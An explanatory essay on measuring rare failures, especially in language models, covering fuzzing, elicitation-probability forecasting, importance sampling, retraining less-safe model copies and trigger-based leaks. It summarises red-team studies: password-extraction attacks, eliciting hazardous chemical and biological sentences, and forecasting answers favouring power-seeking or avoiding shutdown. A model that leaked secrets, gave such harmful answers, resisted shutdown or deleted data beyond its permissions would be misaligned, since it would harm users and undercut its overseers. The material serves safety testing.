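Some failures depend on conditions in a system's surroundings. In fault injection, engineers create these conditions deliberately, for example by cutting a connection, filling a disk or delaying a reply. The payment program that pays twice when the bank is slow would pass any number of tests with a stand-in bank that confirms immediately, but a single test would reveal the double payment if the stand-in waited a minute before confirming.

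Fuzzing can help find which value of an input causes a failure, but engineers must first choose the right input to vary. Before CrowdStrike released the faulty sensor, it had used fuzzing and fault injection with the pattern files then in use. If the fuzzer varied only the messages that the sensor examined, it could have tried trillions without making the sensor read field 21. The company has since fuzzed the template itself and begun fuzzing other templates.

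Something in the prompt usually triggers a language model's failures, and there are too many possible prompts to try them all. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes training one model to write prompts that make another model behave in a chosen way. The tester specifies the behaviour either as an exact text for the second model to produce or as a written description. The training favours varied, readable prompts, because earlier search methods often produced gibberish that a developer could easily block.

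Someone still has to specify which behaviour to search for, and finding a failure doesn't show how common it is. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss others because it explores the wrong kind of input. They propose a way to forecast failures from ordinary queries on which the model behaved well.

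### Extrapolating from near misses

Suppose a model refuses two harmful requests. If a user kept repeating them, the model would comply with the first once in 1,000 tries and with the second once in a trillion. These rates are the requests' elicitation probabilities. The two refusals look the same, even though the first request is a near miss.

Engineers can sometimes measure an elicitation probability without seeing a failure. They take a specific harmful sentence and multiply the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens. The product is the exact chance that the model would answer with that sentence, even if that chance is one in a billion.

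In a random sample of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 exceeds, and the tenth highest is roughly the level that one in 100 exceeds. The ten highest values therefore show how quickly the probability rises as queries become more unusual. If this trend continues, engineers can estimate the level that one query in 100,000 exceeds without finding such a query.

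The trend is easier to extend if it is a straight line, so Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability, P, into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln P)

They then assume that the score exceeded by one query in n follows the line

ψ(n) = A + B × ln n

and choose A and B to fit the ten highest scores. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. According to this theory, the largest values from many different distributions approach one of three standard shapes, and one of the three gives this straight line.

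Here is an invented example. The first two rows come from a sample of 1,000 queries, and the other three are forecasts:

| Share of queries that exceed this level | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 in a million | −1.76 | 1 in 340 |

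The score rises by 0.29 with each row. If the engineers had sampled one response to each of their 1,000 queries, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. Yet the worst of a million queries would produce the harmful sentence about once in 340 tries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers measured how likely several Claude models were to respond to each query with a specific harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

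The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the whole sample of scores. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Across all sample sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average error fell with larger samples, from a factor of about 100 with 100 queries to about 20 with 1,000.

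Defining failure as a single sentence is also narrow, since a model can give the same harmful information in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce such a response more than half the time. But this took at least a million responses, which removes much of the advantage of a small sample.

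The researchers also forecast how models would answer multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. Here each input was a different set of standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant. On questions where no instructions in the sample made the model prefer the bad action, forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. This advantage was much smaller than in the forecasts about dangerous substances.

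All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same pool and acknowledge that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model. They suggest measuring elicitation probabilities after release as well. In a staged rollout, engineers could update the forecast at each stage with queries from real users.

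### When the trend doesn't continue

Even if the small and large sets of queries come from the same source, the small one may lack a rare kind of query that the large one contains. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, studied this problem with a model that was given a secret password and told never to reveal it. Most of the prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password, but 0.32% were much stronger attacks that a computer search had produced.

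A sample of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of the strong attacks, while a set of 891 will usually contain at least one. If the small sample contains none, the line is fitted only to ordinary attempts, so the forecast can be far too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum found something similar with real prompts. They took WildChat conversations marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

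They proposed training the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small sample and the remainder, and rewarded the model when the forecast from the sample matched the remainder. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that changed the model very little reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about three.

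Such training needs a safeguard because a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without one, the squared forecast error fell to about a ninth of what it had been, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

Extrapolation also requires a measure of closeness to failure, which many systems don't have. The mail filter either misreads a letter or it doesn't. CrowdStrike's sensor could read field 20, so a pattern that used it was no closer to a crash than one that used field 1. Engineers could not have predicted the crash by extrapolating from four months of such patterns.

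### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling lets engineers test mostly where failures are likely and still estimate how often they occur in real use. Suppose 1% of a coding agent's conversations involve deleting files. The engineers suspect these are the dangerous ones, so they replay 50,000 of them along with 50,000 others. Deletions now make up half of the test, so each one should count as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a conversation, and each of the others as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

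If the test shows five failures, all in conversations about deletion, the estimated failure rate is

(5 × 0.02) / 100,000 = 1 in a million

An ordinary replay of 100,000 conversations would have included only about 1,000 deletions, with a 10% chance of showing even one failure.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the engineers guessed which conversations cause failures. They saw no failures in the 50,000 other conversations, but by the rule of three, the failure rate in conversations of that kind could still be as high as 6 in 100,000. Such conversations make up 99% of real use, so the true overall rate could be about 60 times the estimate.

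The same calculation works for anything whose probability the engineers know. Let r(x) be the probability of x in real use and t(x) its probability in the test, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is the sum of r(x) × h(x) over every possible x. Multiplying and dividing by t(x) leaves it unchanged:

p = sum of t(x) × [r(x) / t(x)] × h(x)

This is the average of [r(x) / t(x)] × h(x) when x comes from the test. So the engineers add up the weights, r(x)/t(x), of all the failures they see and divide by the number of samples. The method requires t(x) to be above zero for every failure that can happen in real use, because weighting can't correct for failures that the test never produces.

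### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to a language model's answers. They first showed how much a single answer can hide. They gave 313 harmful queries from a standard safety test to five models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. On the first try, each model always chose its most probable next token. The researchers then sampled 10,000 random answers to every query and had another model judge which were harmful:

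| Model | Queries with a harmful answer on one try | Queries with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% is the share of queries, not answers. For many of those queries, nearly every answer was a refusal. But thousands of people may send a popular model the same request, so some of them would get a harmful answer. Even the queries that produced no harmful answers could have elicitation probabilities of up to about 3 in 10,000.

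Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues instead altered each model to give harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered version, and weighted the samples to estimate the original model's rate of harmful answers.

Suppose the original model can give two harmful answers to a query, and an altered version gives both of them much more often:

| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
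|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2 |

About 50 of 100 samples from the altered model are harmful. Each has a weight of 0.0002, so their weights add up to 0.01. Dividing by the 100 samples gives 0.0001, the original model's true rate. The typical error is about 10% of that rate. Sampling from the original model would take about a million answers to be equally precise.

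The saving is this large only because the altered model made both harmful answers more common by the same factor. If it had given answer A 49.9% of the time and answer B 0.1% of the time, B would have a weight of 0.02. Most sets of 100 samples would contain no B and give an estimate about 20% too low. About one set in ten would contain at least one B and give an estimate nearly three times the true value or more.

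Real altered models are much harder to use than the one in the table. Angell and colleagues blended their altered model with the original to avoid extreme weights, and searched for the blend that gave the most stable estimates. Their method matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

They checked these estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per query. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that many samples contain one harmful answer on average, so the comparison is rough. They also excluded queries where ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. The results are therefore good evidence that the method saves samples on failures that ordinary sampling can barely detect, but much weaker evidence about rarer ones.

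The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. It also needs examples of harmful answers to build the altered version, and a grader that almost never flags a harmless answer. In the table above, a refusal has a weight of 2. If the grader wrongly flags one refusal among 100 samples, the estimate rises by 0.02, which is 200 times the true rate. Engineers can reduce this error by having a person check the flagged answers with the largest weights.

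Each estimate applies only to the exact wording of a query. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one query to Phi-4, the worst rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be very wrong for the same request in a user's own words.

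To deal with this, the researchers combined their estimates with extreme value theory. They used 30% of the reworded queries to forecast the risk from the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But they split the queries at random, so almost every query in the larger group closely resembled one in the smaller group. Forecasting the risk from entirely new queries would probably be harder.

### Reaching much rarer failures

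*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extended importance sampling to events as rare as one in a billion. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion answers to estimate such a rate with a standard error of 10% of its value.

Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the failure, and collecting them can be as hard as estimating its rate. Yang and colleagues instead retrain a copy of the model to increase a signal that tends to accompany the failure. Suppose the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. Engineers could train the copy to issue delete commands more often, even though most would fail for lack of permission. A penalty keeps the copy from changing more than necessary, because a copy that reaches the failure only in strange ways would give poor estimates for the original.

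They tested the method on more than 300 events in two small models. They mostly chose harmless events, such as a particular token appearing in the output, because they could calculate the true probabilities of those another way. For single-token events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for a typical event rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

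That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but not to compare two similar models. It is also unclear how well the method works for complicated failures, where a suitable signal may be hard to find.

An altered model can also miss an entire way of failing. In a comment on Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026), a reader imagines a model that occasionally insults users with one of two words. It uses the first word once in a million answers and the second once in 100,000. The altered version uses the first word constantly and the second almost never. Engineers who sample from the altered version see plenty of insults, all with similar weights, and estimate a rate of one in a million, when the true rate is eleven times that. Yang and colleagues warn that, with their own method too, engineers can't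 tell from the weights of the failures they have seen whether they have missed others.

Pernice and Aranguri mix the original model with a less safe version in varying proportions, measure how often each mixture complies with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model. Suppose a half-and-half mixture complies 10% of the time, and a mixture with three quarters of the original complies 0.1% of the time. The rate has fallen by a factor of 100, so if the trend continues, the original complies once in 100,000 tries.

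With Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, this method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to distinguish equally well between requests the model complied with at least once in 100,000 tries and requests it never complied with. Sorting requests into two groups is easier than estimating each rate accurately, so the saving may not apply to estimating rates. Pernice and Aranguri also only observed the straight-line trend, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

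### Approaching a failure in steps

Engineers can also find a rare failure, and estimate how often it occurs, by following the series of more common events that leads to it. If one answer in ten starts to go wrong, one in ten of those gets worse, and so on for six steps, the failure occurs once in a million answers. Each step is common enough to measure with a modest sample.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use this idea without altering the model. They start many answers at once, pause them at intervals, and sort the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to end in a failure. They then copy the ones that seem most likely to fail and drop some of the rest.

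Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished answers look promising, meaning more likely than the rest to end in a failure. The researchers replace the 100 answers with 50 copies of the promising ones and 50 of the others. The promising group still represents only 2% of what the model would write, so each copy in it has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If 5 of those copies end in a failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. If each promising answer has a 10% chance of failing, as 5 failures in 50 copies suggests, the original two would have had only about a 19% chance of producing a failure without the copying.

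Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is correct on average, no matter how the answers are sorted. But if the sorting is poor, most runs will find no failure and return zero, while a few will return a number much too high. Engineers who run the method only once could easily get an estimate of zero.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to prompts instead of answers. They estimate how often models write far too much, which wastes computing. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that get the longest replies, changes them slightly, and repeats this until the replies are long enough to count as failures. Some estimates took as few as 200 replies. The method needs no access to a model's internal workings, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

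This works because length has a natural scale, so a fairly long reply is a step towards an extremely long one. A program builds the prompts from random numbers and another model's vocabulary, so they are artificial. Eshra and colleagues say their results are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but do not estimate how often real users will see the behaviour.

### Triggers unlike anything in the sample

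Suppose a language model reveals private data whenever a prompt contains the name of a certain software tool, and never otherwise. The tool will come out next year, so no current prompt mentions it.

If engineers measure elicitation probabilities on today's prompts, the highest values will be close to zero, and extending a line through them will give a forecast of negligible risk. If they alter the model so that it often reveals data, they will see many failures on today's prompts, but the weights will correctly scale the estimate down to almost zero. Both estimates are accurate for prompts that don't contain the name.

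Approaching the failure in steps doesn't help either, because a prompt that contains half of the name is no closer to triggering it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a milder form of this problem. Importance sampling often finds no prompts that cause a very rare output, and then it estimates the output's rate as exactly zero. The true rates of the events in the study were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

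Parulekar and Liu search through the model's internal activity instead of through text. Internal activity varies more smoothly, so fewer estimates come out as zero. They have to assume how that activity is distributed, based on inputs they have already seen. The search would still miss a trigger that produces a completely different kind of activity.

The engineers could use a Good–Turing estimate to work out how often unfamiliar kinds of prompt turn up today, but not how many prompts will mention the tool after it comes out. The most practical test is to put the tool's name in a prompt. Someone has to think of doing this, but the developers who connect a new tool to the model will know its name before any user does, so they can run a few hundred prompts that mention it before they make it available.
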